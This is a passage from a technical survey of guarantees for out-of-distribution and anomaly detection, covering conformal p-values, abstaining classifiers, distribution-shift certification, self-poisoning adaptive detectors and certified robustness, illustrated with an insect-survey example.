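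In experiments on five datasets, adding synthetic anomalies to a plain classifier's training data improved its results on 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly it had not been trained on. Without the synthetic anomalies, the classifier did worse than guessing on two kinds of network attack. For one of these, attacks that probe a network for weaknesses, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.18 to 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for guessing. Results were mixed for detectors based on autoencoders.

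Lau and colleagues also prove a bound similar to the earlier one, but it depends on the size of the smallest of three samples: normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies. Known anomalies are usually the scarcest, so a designer with only 50 of them can't improve the bound by collecting more normal data.

### Learning from an unsorted catch

An ecologist can get real examples of new species without identifying any of them, because a fresh catch from the stream contains known insects and a share π of new ones. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that training a classifier to separate examples of known insects from the unsorted catch is enough to detect the new ones, even though most of the catch is known.

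The reason is a short calculation. If p is the density of known insects and q the density of new ones, the catch has density (1 − π)p + πq. Dividing by p gives

density of the catch / density of known insects = (1 − π) + π × r(x),

where r(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the likelihood ratio that the best detector would use. The right-hand side increases with r(x) whenever π is above zero, so both ratios rank insects in the same order. The ecologist doesn't need to know π, p or q.

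The method works even in the ecologist's second stream, where the new species has the same average length as the known insects but varies less. A single new insect looks normal. But if the new species makes up 10% of the catch, insects of average length are 10% more common in the catch than among the known insects, and very long or short ones are 10% less common. With enough data, a classifier can learn this difference.

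The amount of data needed depends strongly on π. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for a set of rules with a finite VC dimension, the detection rate falls short of the best possible by at most a sampling error divided by π. If 1% of the catch is new, missing every new insect changes the share of the catch that the detector flags by at most one percentage point, so the ecologist needs a very accurate classifier to learn anything about the new insects. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a catch with 1% new insects requires about 100 times as much data as one with 10%.

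### A guaranteed detection rate

Blanchard and colleagues' method limits false alarms and comes close to the best detection rate, but that rate might still be low. Dietterich's group wanted to choose the detection rate in advance. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show how to do this for any anomaly score if the designer knows π. The algorithm takes a clean sample of known insects, an unsorted catch and the highest acceptable miss rate β:

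1. Compute the anomaly score of every insect in both samples.
2. For each possible threshold t, find F₀(t), the share of the clean sample with scores of at most t, and F_m(t), the same share for the unsorted catch.
3. Estimate the share of new insects with scores of at most t as F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − π)F₀(t)] / π.
4. Use the largest t for which F_a(t) is at most β, and flag every insect that scores above it.

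For example, suppose both samples contain 10,000 insects and π is 10%, so the catch contains about 9,000 known insects and 1,000 new ones. Suppose also that 92% of the clean sample and 8,330 insects in the catch score at most t. About 92% of the 9,000 known insects, or 8,280, should be among those 8,330. The other 50 must be new, so a detector with threshold t misses about 5% of the new insects and flags 8% of the known ones.

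The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the clean sample had given 92.5% instead of 92%, the estimated miss rate would have been 0.5% instead of 5%. In general, if both measured shares are off by at most e, the estimated miss rate can be off by e × (2 − π)/π, which is 19e when π is 10% and 199e when it is 1%. Combining this with a standard limit on sampling error gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector catches at least a share 1 − β − ε of new insects if each sample contains more than

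n = ½ × log[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

insects. Setting β, ε and δ to 5% guarantees a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. Each sample then needs about 7,900 insects if half the catch is new, 315,000 if 10% is new, and 35 million if 1% is new.

These numbers are pessimistic. In a test on simulated data with 1% anomalies and 10,000 samples of each kind, the target detection rate was 98% and the algorithm averaged 93%. The theorem would have required about 6.4 million samples to guarantee the rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. Still, the average fell short of the target, so rare anomalies remain a difficulty in practice.

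The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. A useless score would have to flag about 95% of everything to catch 95% of the new insects. On six standard datasets, with a 95% target, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

The designer rarely knows π. An upper bound is enough if known insects don't tend to score higher than the catch as a whole, which is true of any reasonable detector. But overestimating π raises the false-alarm rate. If the ecologist in the example used 11% instead of 10%, the estimated miss rate at the same threshold would rise from 5% to 13%, so the algorithm would set a lower threshold. In the experiments, overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points.

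An ecologist could bound π by having an entomologist identify a random part of the catch. If 3 of 300 insects were new, the best estimate would be 1%, but a 95% upper confidence limit would be about 2.6%. That overestimate is larger than any in the experiments. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues had not found a method that calculates a guaranteed upper bound from the two samples. No such method can exist without further assumptions, because some of the new insects might have exactly the same scores as known ones, and the samples would then contain no evidence of them.

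The theorem also assumes that future anomalies come from the same distribution as those in the catch, though their frequency may change. Dietterich and colleagues call this the assumption of a well-defined anomaly distribution. They consider it reasonable for repeated cases of known machine failures, but risky for fraud, for devices that can fail in new ways, and for users whose idea of an anomaly changes. It is plausible for a stream survey, at least until the season changes or another species arrives.

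### Filtering unlabelled data

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also uses unlabelled data from where the system will be used, but tries to find the anomalies in it before training the detector. Its method, SAL, starts with a classifier trained on labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input, SAL computes the gradient, which describes how training on that input, with the classifier's own prediction as the label, would change the network's weights. It then subtracts the average gradient of the ID data and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. Inputs that lie far out along this direction become candidate anomalies, and SAL trains a detector to separate them from the ID data.

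Du and colleagues prove that the final detector comes close to the best one available if the classifier has a very low loss on ID data, the unlabelled data differ enough from the ID data, and both samples are large compared with the number of parameters in the network. The last condition is hard to meet because modern networks often have more parameters than training images. The bound also contains constants that a designer would have to estimate, so unlike the 2018 algorithm, it doesn't provide a threshold with a known detection rate.

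The results are very good. The table gives the average FPR@95 across five OOD datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and anomalies making up 10% of the unlabelled data.

| Method | Training data | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | ID only | 42.8% |
| Outlier exposure | ID and unlabelled | 18.9% |
| WOODS, an earlier method for unlabelled data | ID and unlabelled | 7.8% |
| SAL | ID and unlabelled | 1.9% |

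In each of these experiments, the anomalies in the unlabelled training data came from the same dataset as those in the test. For example, a detector that had to find house numbers had already trained on a mixture that contained them. The figures therefore apply to recurring anomalies and aren't comparable with results for detectors that never trained on data from the test distribution.

When the anomalies were pictures of textures, the filter missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the normal images. Since normal images were nine times as common, about a third of the images it selected must have been normal. Even so, the final detector's FPR@95 on textures was only 5.7%. Blanchard and colleagues' result helps explain this low rate. Normal images among the training anomalies don't change the best ranking, so they mostly make it harder to learn from limited data.

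### Labelled failures

Detecting false statements by chatbots, or hallucinations, is a similar problem. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat it as a hypothesis test and compare it to OOD detection. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* examines how labelled examples of errors help with detection.

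In its model, the true statements form an unknown set K, which is one of a known list of candidate sets, and the chatbot's possible outputs form a set G. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in a sequence that eventually includes every one, and can check whether any given statement is in G. After each step, it outputs an answer to whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if all its answers are correct from some point on.

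Suppose the statements are numbered, the chatbot can produce all of them, and either all are true or exactly one is false. If all are true, then after seeing only finitely many statements, the detector must conclude that the chatbot makes no errors. An opponent can then withhold one statement that hasn't appeared yet and keep showing the others. This is exactly what the detector would see if that statement were false, so it must eventually change its answer. The opponent then reveals the missing statement, waits for the detector to change back, and withholds another. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true, but the detector never settles on an answer.

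More generally, detection in this model is exactly as hard as identifying K from true statements alone, the problem in Gold's theory. One direction of the proof is simple, because once the learner has identified K, the detector can check the possible statements one by one for any that are in G but not in K.

For the other direction, the learner treats each candidate set as a chatbot's output. It rejects any candidate that lacks a true statement the learner has already seen, and uses the hallucination detector to reject any candidate that contains a false statement. Eventually, the first candidate that passes both checks is K.

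Angluin showed in 1980 which lists of sets a learner can identify, and few lists qualify. The paper's own example of an impossible case is mistaken. Its candidates for K are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. The smallest number in K will eventually appear, and it identifies K.

With labelled errors, a simple method always works. The detector receives every possible statement in turn, labelled true or false, and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a false one that the chatbot can produce. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually receive it.

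The paper presents this as theoretical support for training chatbots with human feedback. That support is limited because the detector only looks up statements that someone has already labelled, whereas a real detector has to generalise to statements that nobody has labelled. The theoretical model also leaves out prompts, wrong labels and time limits, and its detector judges the chatbot as a whole instead of individual answers. These simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since a task that is impossible under easy conditions should remain so under harder ones, but they weaken the positive result, since a task that is possible under easy conditions may not be possible under harder ones.

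A more practical benefit of labelled failures is that designers can use them to measure a detection rate, just as they can use known insects to measure a false-alarm rate. This works only if the failures are a random sample that the detector didn't train on. Dietterich and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly shows an analyst the most anomalous case and adjusts the detector according to the analyst's verdict. They report that such feedback can double or triple the efficiency of finding anomalies. But the analyst sees only cases with high anomaly scores, so designers can't use the verdicts to estimate how many anomalies the detector misses.

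## What can be guaranteed without knowing what anomalies look like?

Designers without labelled failures can still guarantee a false-alarm rate, because it depends only on normal data. If they also have unlabelled inputs from where the system will be used, they can limit how often a classifier gives wrong answers there, as long as it is allowed to decline to answer.

### A false-alarm rate for any score

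Suppose the ecologist sets aside 999 known insects that play no part in training the network or choosing the score, and then another known insect arrives. The 1,000 insects are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. If they are exchangeable, the new insect is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th by score, so the probability that it is among the ten highest is 1%.

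The **conformal p-value** expresses this rank as a share:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

The ecologist flags an insect if p is at most 0.01, meaning that no more than nine of the 999 held-out insects score at least as high as the new one. The probability of flagging a known insect is then exactly 1%, or less if scores can tie. This result doesn't depend on the choice of score or network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

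The guarantee also doesn't cover the detection rate, which depends on the score. With a random score, the test catches 1% of new species. It catches all of them if the score ranks every new insect above every known one, and none if it ranks them all below. With low density as the score, this 1% test would catch 28% of the new species in the ecologist's first stream, where they are longer than the known insects. In the second stream, where they have the same average length but vary less, it would catch about one in four million.

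The 1% is also an average over all known insects, and some kinds may raise far more false alarms than others. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) addresses this problem in programs that draw a box around each object in a photograph. In its simple example, half the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar objects' scores average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar objects score 2 higher. A single threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects flags about 10% of those in small boxes and practically none in large boxes, and it misses every unfamiliar object in a large box. Ranking each box only against boxes of the same size around familiar objects makes the false-alarm rate 5% for both sizes and raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

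An ecologist could do the same with insect size, camera type, or any other property known when the picture arrives. But each group needs its own held-out inputs, and these must be exchangeable with future inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that boxes from the detector's own training images may not be exchangeable with future ones.

### One calibration set, many inputs

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 insects that the ecologist might have set aside. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise that a user has only one such set. The false-alarm rate varies between sets according to a known distribution, which is Beta(10, 990) in this case. About 7% of ecologists would unknowingly get a set with a false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

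A stricter cutoff fixes this. If the ecologist flags an insect only when at most five held-out insects score as high, there is a 93% chance that the false-alarm rate for that set is at most 1%. This calculation is for one cutoff chosen in advance, but Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for every cutoff at once. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% confidence, their simplest adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

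Someone checking the flagged insects will care more about what share of the flags are wrong. The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are really ID, counting the share as zero when the detector flags nothing. At a cutoff t, about m × t of m known insects will have p-values below t by chance. If r insects in the catch have p-values that low, the fraction of false flags is roughly mt/r. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

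The usual proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below α assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same held-out inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if those inputs have low scores, all the p-values tend to be too small. This dependence can invalidate some tests, such as Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. For a large batch three times the size of the held-out set, Fisher's method gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR below α, because the dependence is always positive.

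They tested it with Isolation Forest on seven datasets. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the target FDR was 20%. The table compares detection rates for ordinary conformal p-values and for p-values adjusted to hold for a particular calibration set.

| Dataset | Ordinary p-values | Adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% |
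| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% |

The same detector with the same guarantee therefore caught nearly all the anomalies on one dataset and none on another. The stronger guarantee reduced detections only slightly where anomalies were easy to detect, but on Digits it eliminated more than three quarters of them.

Rare anomalies cause a further problem, because a conformal p-value computed from n held-out examples can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Suppose a catch of 10,000 insects includes 50 from new species, and the score ranks all 50 above every known insect. With 999 held-out insects, the new insects all have p-values of 0.001. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure flags insects with this p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. About ten known insects will also have p-values this low, for a total of about 60, so the procedure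 will usually flag nothing even though the score ranks the insects perfectly. With 1,999 held-out insects, the smallest p-value is 0.0005, the required number falls to 50, and the procedure flags all the new insects.

The FDR is also an average over batches, so the share of false flags in a particular batch can be larger than the FDR. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share. These bounds hold for all cutoffs at once, so a user can choose a cutoff after seeing the results. All these guarantees apply to the flagged insects that the entomologist checks, not to the unflagged ones whose names a biologist uses to judge the health of the stream.

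### Declining to answer

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that would help the biologist. A learner gets n labelled training inputs from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from any source, even an adversary who knows the classifier and isn't limited to making small changes to real inputs. The learner produces a classifier and a rule for when to abstain, aiming to make few errors on the test inputs it accepts and to reject few inputs from P.

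Abstaining is necessary because nobody can know the correct label for an input far from all the training data. The unlabelled test inputs are necessary because even an excellent classifier makes some mistakes, and an adversary can submit one misclassified input thousands of times. Each copy looks normal alone, but a dense cluster of copies where there was little training data is suspicious.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly:

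1. Train a classifier h from the class that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2, because it agrees with h on the training data. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while the inputs that h gets wrong and the algorithm has not rejected make up more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. Every round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so a standard argument from learning theory shows that it will rarely reject new inputs from P.

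With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong and the share of fresh inputs from P that it rejects are at most

ε = √(2d × log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n,

where d is the VC dimension of the class. For ranges of lengths, d is 2, and a limit of 5% with 95% confidence requires about 25,200 inputs in each sample. If d is 1,000, it requires about 20 million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithms, no algorithm can have a better rate for every class.

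An ecologist could use this to find new species by training on insects that all have the label "known". If some rule in the class separates known insects from new ones, Rejectron limits how many new insects it accepts as known, as a share of the whole catch. The impossibility theorems about learning from normal data alone don't apply, because the catch contains the new insects. But if only 1% of the catch is new, a limit of 5% guarantees nothing, because Rejectron could accept every new insect and still meet it. To guarantee rejecting at least half of them, the ecologist needs a limit of 0.5%, which requires about 3.65 million insects in each sample even when d is 2.

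Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simplified version, which trains a program to separate training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever clearly belongs to the test set. The classifier had learned eight lowercase letters. Half of each test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was either capitals or thousands of barely altered copies of misclassified letters. The simplified method had low error and rejection rates on both tests. SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the test with capitals but 76.8% on the test with altered copies.

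There is no fixed limit on how many test inputs the method rejects. If someone replaces 30% of the ordinary inputs, it may reject up to 30% plus ε, and if the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, it may reject them all. It also needs all the test inputs before it can decide which to reject. This is easy for a stream survey, where a catch arrives all at once, but harder for a self-driving car. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that must answer immediately could still run the check daily and review its earlier answers.

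### Certify or report a shift

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the best classifier in a class, and this is computationally intractable even for many simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can deliver in reasonable time. Their learner gets the same two samples but makes one decision about the whole test set. It either returns a classifier or reports a shift, and must meet two conditions with high probability:

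- **Soundness:** if it returns a classifier, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it returns a classifier.

One way to do this is to compare moments, which are averages of products of measurements. Moments up to degree 2 include the average length, how much length varies, and how length correlates with width. The learner reports a shift if any moment up to degree k differs too much between the samples. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

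The method works when the correct rule always lies between two polynomials that are nearly equal on the training data. The squared gap between them is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the data. If enough moments of the training and test data match, the gap is small on the test data too, and the correct rule still lies between the polynomials. The learner can therefore certify its classifier without test labels.

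Klivans and colleagues give algorithms for learning several simple kinds of rule, assuming that the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. With d measurements, learning a rule with a single straight boundary takes time d^O(log 1/ε). They also prove that testing for a shift can make learning much harder. The time needed to learn an arbitrary convex region grows roughly like 2^√d when there is no shift, but at least as fast as 2^(cd), for some constant c, when the learner must also certify its result.

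*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with bounded inputs and one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks with more general units, the running-time bound contains 2 raised to an exponent that is proportional to 1/ε and doubles with every layer. At 50 layers, the doubling alone multiplies that exponent by about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, so the theorem has no practical use for modern image classifiers.

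Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that reporting a shift in the whole test set and deciding which inputs to reject are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in running time, when the training distribution can be anything. Whenever a learner reports a shift, it has distinguished the training sample from the test sample. The proof turns this into a test that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance, and then combines many such tests. Together they divide the input space into regions where the learner certifies a classifier, regions that contain almost only test inputs, and regions that contain almost only training inputs. The rule for abstaining is to reject inputs in the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

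Abstaining was already known to be hard for rules with a single straight boundary, under standard assumptions about computation. The equivalence shows that certifying these rules is hard too, so some assumption about the training data is necessary unless the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it gets the test set. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for straight boundaries that requests labels this way and makes no assumptions about either distribution. An ecologist might find it difficult to use, because an entomologist would have to label the requested inputs, and some may not correspond to any real insect.

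If the training distribution is known and convenient, abstaining can also be computationally efficient. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that repeatedly searches for a polynomial whose average is much larger on the test inputs given a certain label than on the training inputs given that label, then rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest. For rules that hold when at least one of s conditions is met, where each condition is a list of yes-or-no facts that must all be true, this reduces the running time from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

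Their error bound also shows what happens when no rule is perfect. If the method may reject a share η of ID inputs, its error on the test inputs is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + best training error) / η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the single rule that does best on both together. With η = 10% and 1% for each of the two training errors, the middle term is already 20%. For an insect classifier that is 90% accurate, if no rule in the class does better, the middle term is at least 200% and the bound is empty. Part of this loss is unavoidable. There are simple cases in which either the error or the rejection rate must be at least proportional to √λ_train.

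A manager deciding whether to use a classifier on a new river could rely on such a certificate, within these limits. But completeness applies only when the two distributions are identical, so a learner may report a shift because of a harmless change in lighting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a version that must accept small changes. Neither version can detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs look the same, which is why λ_test remains in the bound.

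### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors learn from the inputs they receive in use so that they can adapt to changes. Such a detector might add the most anomalous-looking inputs from each batch to a memory of OOD examples, then give higher scores to inputs that resemble those examples. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. If a batch contains only known insects, the detector still adds the strangest of them to its memory. Similar known insects then get higher scores, so the detector is more likely to add them next time.

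Let ρ be the share of the memory that consists of wrongly added ID inputs, and let q(ρ) be the expected share of the next additions that are wrong. In Balachandran's measurements, q(ρ) was very close to a straight line, a + bρ. The memory stops changing on average when ρ = a + bρ, which gives

ρ = a / (1 − b)

if b is below 1 and the result is at most 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.945, which are about the measured values, ρ settles at 0.91. A clean memory would make only 5% of additions wrong, but the feedback multiplies this by 18. If b is 1 or more, the memory eventually fills up with ID inputs, however small a is.

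Balachandran tested 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and documents. When anomalies arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the inputs, more than 90% of the OOD memory consisted of ID inputs. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than if it had never updated, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. The problem was worse when anomalies were rarer, because more batches contained nothing that belonged in the memory.

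The theory explains why this collapse happens better than it predicts when. The measured values of b came close to the threshold of 1 but never reached it. Balachandran attributes this closeness to the detector's rule of adding a fixed share of every batch, so b is partly a product of the design. In all 96 cases, the predicted contamination rate at which the memory goes bad matched the observed rate only to within a factor of about three, and the experiments used only four rates.

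The remedy is to decide what to add using conformal p-values computed from a fixed set of held-out ID inputs, never from the memory itself. This limits the number of wrong additions regardless of what is already in the memory, even if an adversary chooses the anomalies. In the main experiments, at most 11.1% of the memory was wrong. But with the same limit on false alarms, the detection rate on these networks was a median of 11 percentage points higher without the memory.

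Balachandran set thresholds for fixed detectors using the networks' training data, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate on new in-distribution inputs was 19.4%. The conformal guarantee didn't apply because the training inputs were not exchangeable with the new ones.

Balachandran's method for correcting the threshold needs only unlabelled inputs from where the detector is used and an upper limit on the share of anomalies among them. Suppose at most 5% of a catch of 10,000 insects is new, so at least 9,500 are known. If the detector flags no more than 950 insects, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 10%, even if every flag is wrong. The full method also leaves a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 tests where the old threshold caused too many false alarms, the new one always kept the rate below 10%, and the average was 4.2%. The median detection rate was 67% of what a perfectly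 set threshold would have achieved.

The weak point is the 5% limit. A designer can set it by policy or estimate it from the p-values. The estimate is reliable only under a condition that nobody can check without labels, because a change in the known insects can look exactly like the arrival of new ones.

Suppose 9,500 insects in the catch are known and their scores haven't changed, while the other 500 are new, with scores distributed like the highest 10% of known scores. Then 950 known insects and all 500 new ones have high scores, for a total of 1,450. The catch would look the same if all 10,000 insects were known but more of them had started to get high scores. A detector that must keep false alarms at 10% in this second case can flag at most 1,000 insects. It can't tell the two cases apart, so the same limit applies when the new species are present. The new insects are evenly mixed among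 the 1,450, so the detector flags at most 69% of the new ones. With labels, the ecologist could flag all 1,450 and find every new insect at the same false-alarm rate.

This ceiling applies to the worst case. The anomalies in Balachandran's tests were easier to distinguish, so a better method might catch more of them. A few labels would also help the ecologist. If the new species were present and an entomologist identified ten randomly chosen high-scoring insects, there would be a 98.5% chance that at least one belonged to the new species.

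## Do guarantees hold at every input, and against an adversary?

A detector that catches 99% of new species may still miss a particular picture every time. This hardly matters in a stream survey, where no one is trying to get insects past the detector. But at a border inspection that screens photographs of imported insects, a smuggler who found one picture that the detector accepts could keep using it.

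Conformal tests limit the average false-alarm rate, and abstention limits the share of errors in a whole batch. A guarantee against an adversary has to cover each input that the adversary might choose. The difference is easy to state for a score s and a threshold λ:

- **Average guarantee:** if X is a random OOD input, then s(X) ≥ λ with probability at least 1 − β.
- **Pointwise guarantee:** s(x′) ≥ λ for every x′ within distance ε of a given OOD input x.

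### Confidence far from the data

Ordinary classifiers fail even on inputs that are extremely far from their training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output max(0, x). Once we know which units are above zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are

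ℓ(x) = Vx + a

for some matrix V and vector a. The patterns of active units divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so it crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one forever. In that region, the logit of class k is

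ℓₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ is row k of V. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 100%. Suppose there are two classes and the top logit gains 0.1 on the other for each unit of α. Ignoring a, the network's confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical in the last region, and it holds for almost every starting input. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

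The same reasoning gives different results for other scores. The maximum logit rises without limit if the largest vₖ · x is positive and falls without limit if it is negative. The Mahalanobis distance grows without limit as long as the features keep changing, so it eventually flags the input. The nearest-neighbour score first scales the features to length 1, so it settles at a fixed value that may be too low to flag the input.

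The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up forever. But Hein and colleagues found a similar problem with images. They scaled up images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the classifier was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Training the network to be unsure about noise and everything near it raised the median factor to 45.3 but couldn't remove the effect, which comes from the network's architecture.

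Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the architecture. They combine the classifier's probability pₖ(x) with two explicit density models, p(x) for ID images and q(x) for stand-in OOD images:

final probability of class k = [pₖ(x) × p(x) + q(x)/K] / [p(x) + q(x)].

Where the density p is much larger than the density q, the final probabilities are close to the classifier's own. Where q is much larger, each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Both densities are mixtures of 100 bell curves, and every curve in q is at least twice as wide as every curve in p. Far from the data, p therefore shrinks much faster than q, so the final probabilities must approach 1/K. Flows and other deep generative models would fit the images better, but nobody knows how to control their densities far from the data.

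In the ecologist's insect example, let p be the standard bell curve for length and q a bell curve with the same centre and twice the spread, and suppose there are 54 known species. Even if the classifier assigns 100% probability to its answer, the final probability can't exceed 67% for an insect of average length. The limit falls to 8% at three standard deviations from the average and to practically 1/54, or 1.9%, at six.

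This construction also gives a pointwise guarantee. A point within distance R of x can be at most R closer than x to the centre of any ID curve, and at most R farther than x from the centre of any OOD curve. Putting these worst cases into the formula gives an upper limit on the confidence at every such point.

Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of random noise and found neighbourhoods in which their network's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. For a network trained with outlier exposure, each of these neighbourhoods contained an image that received more confidence than a typical in-distribution image. The softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis score failed in every neighbourhood too. With the guarantee, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

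However, random noise is the easiest kind of OOD input. A photograph of a leaf is much closer to the photographs of insects than noise is, and a density model made of 100 bell curves is too crude to separate the leaf from the insects.

### Certifying a neighbourhood

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein extended pointwise guarantees to ordinary pictures in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They wanted to limit a classifier's confidence on every image that differs from a given OOD image by at most ε in each pixel value. They couldn't check all these images one by one, so they used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the value each unit could take.

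Suppose two pixels are both 0.5 and can each change by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a unit adds them, its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If it subtracts one from the other, its output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. Repeating this for each layer gives an upper bound on how far any logit can exceed any other, and therefore on the confidence. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence can't be higher than 15.5%.

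The intervals are always valid but often too wide. If two units copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that this extra width accumulates from layer to layer. The network therefore has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this by adding the upper limit on confidence for 50 million stand-in images to the training loss.

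The table shows their results. The guaranteed AUROC assumes that each OOD image receives the highest confidence the intervals allow anywhere in its neighbourhood. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The brackets in the last column give the accuracy of a normally trained network.

| ID data | ε | OOD images | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 96.3% (95.5%) |
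| Digits | 0.3 | Clothes | 100.0% | 78.0% | 98.7% (99.4%) |
| Digits | 0.3 | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% | 98.7% (99.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, limit applied to 80% of stand-ins | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 90.1% (90.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, limit applied to all stand-ins | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 90.1% (90.1%) |

The guarantee is nearly perfect when the OOD images look nothing like house numbers, but weak for near-OOD images, with letters an extreme case. The network never trained on letters, yet it separates unaltered ones from digits very well. Its guaranteed AUROC for letters is only 3.3%, but when Bitterwolf and colleagues searched for the most misleading altered letters, the AUROC fell only to 53.8%. The true worst case is between these figures, so the low guarantee may largely reflect wide intervals.

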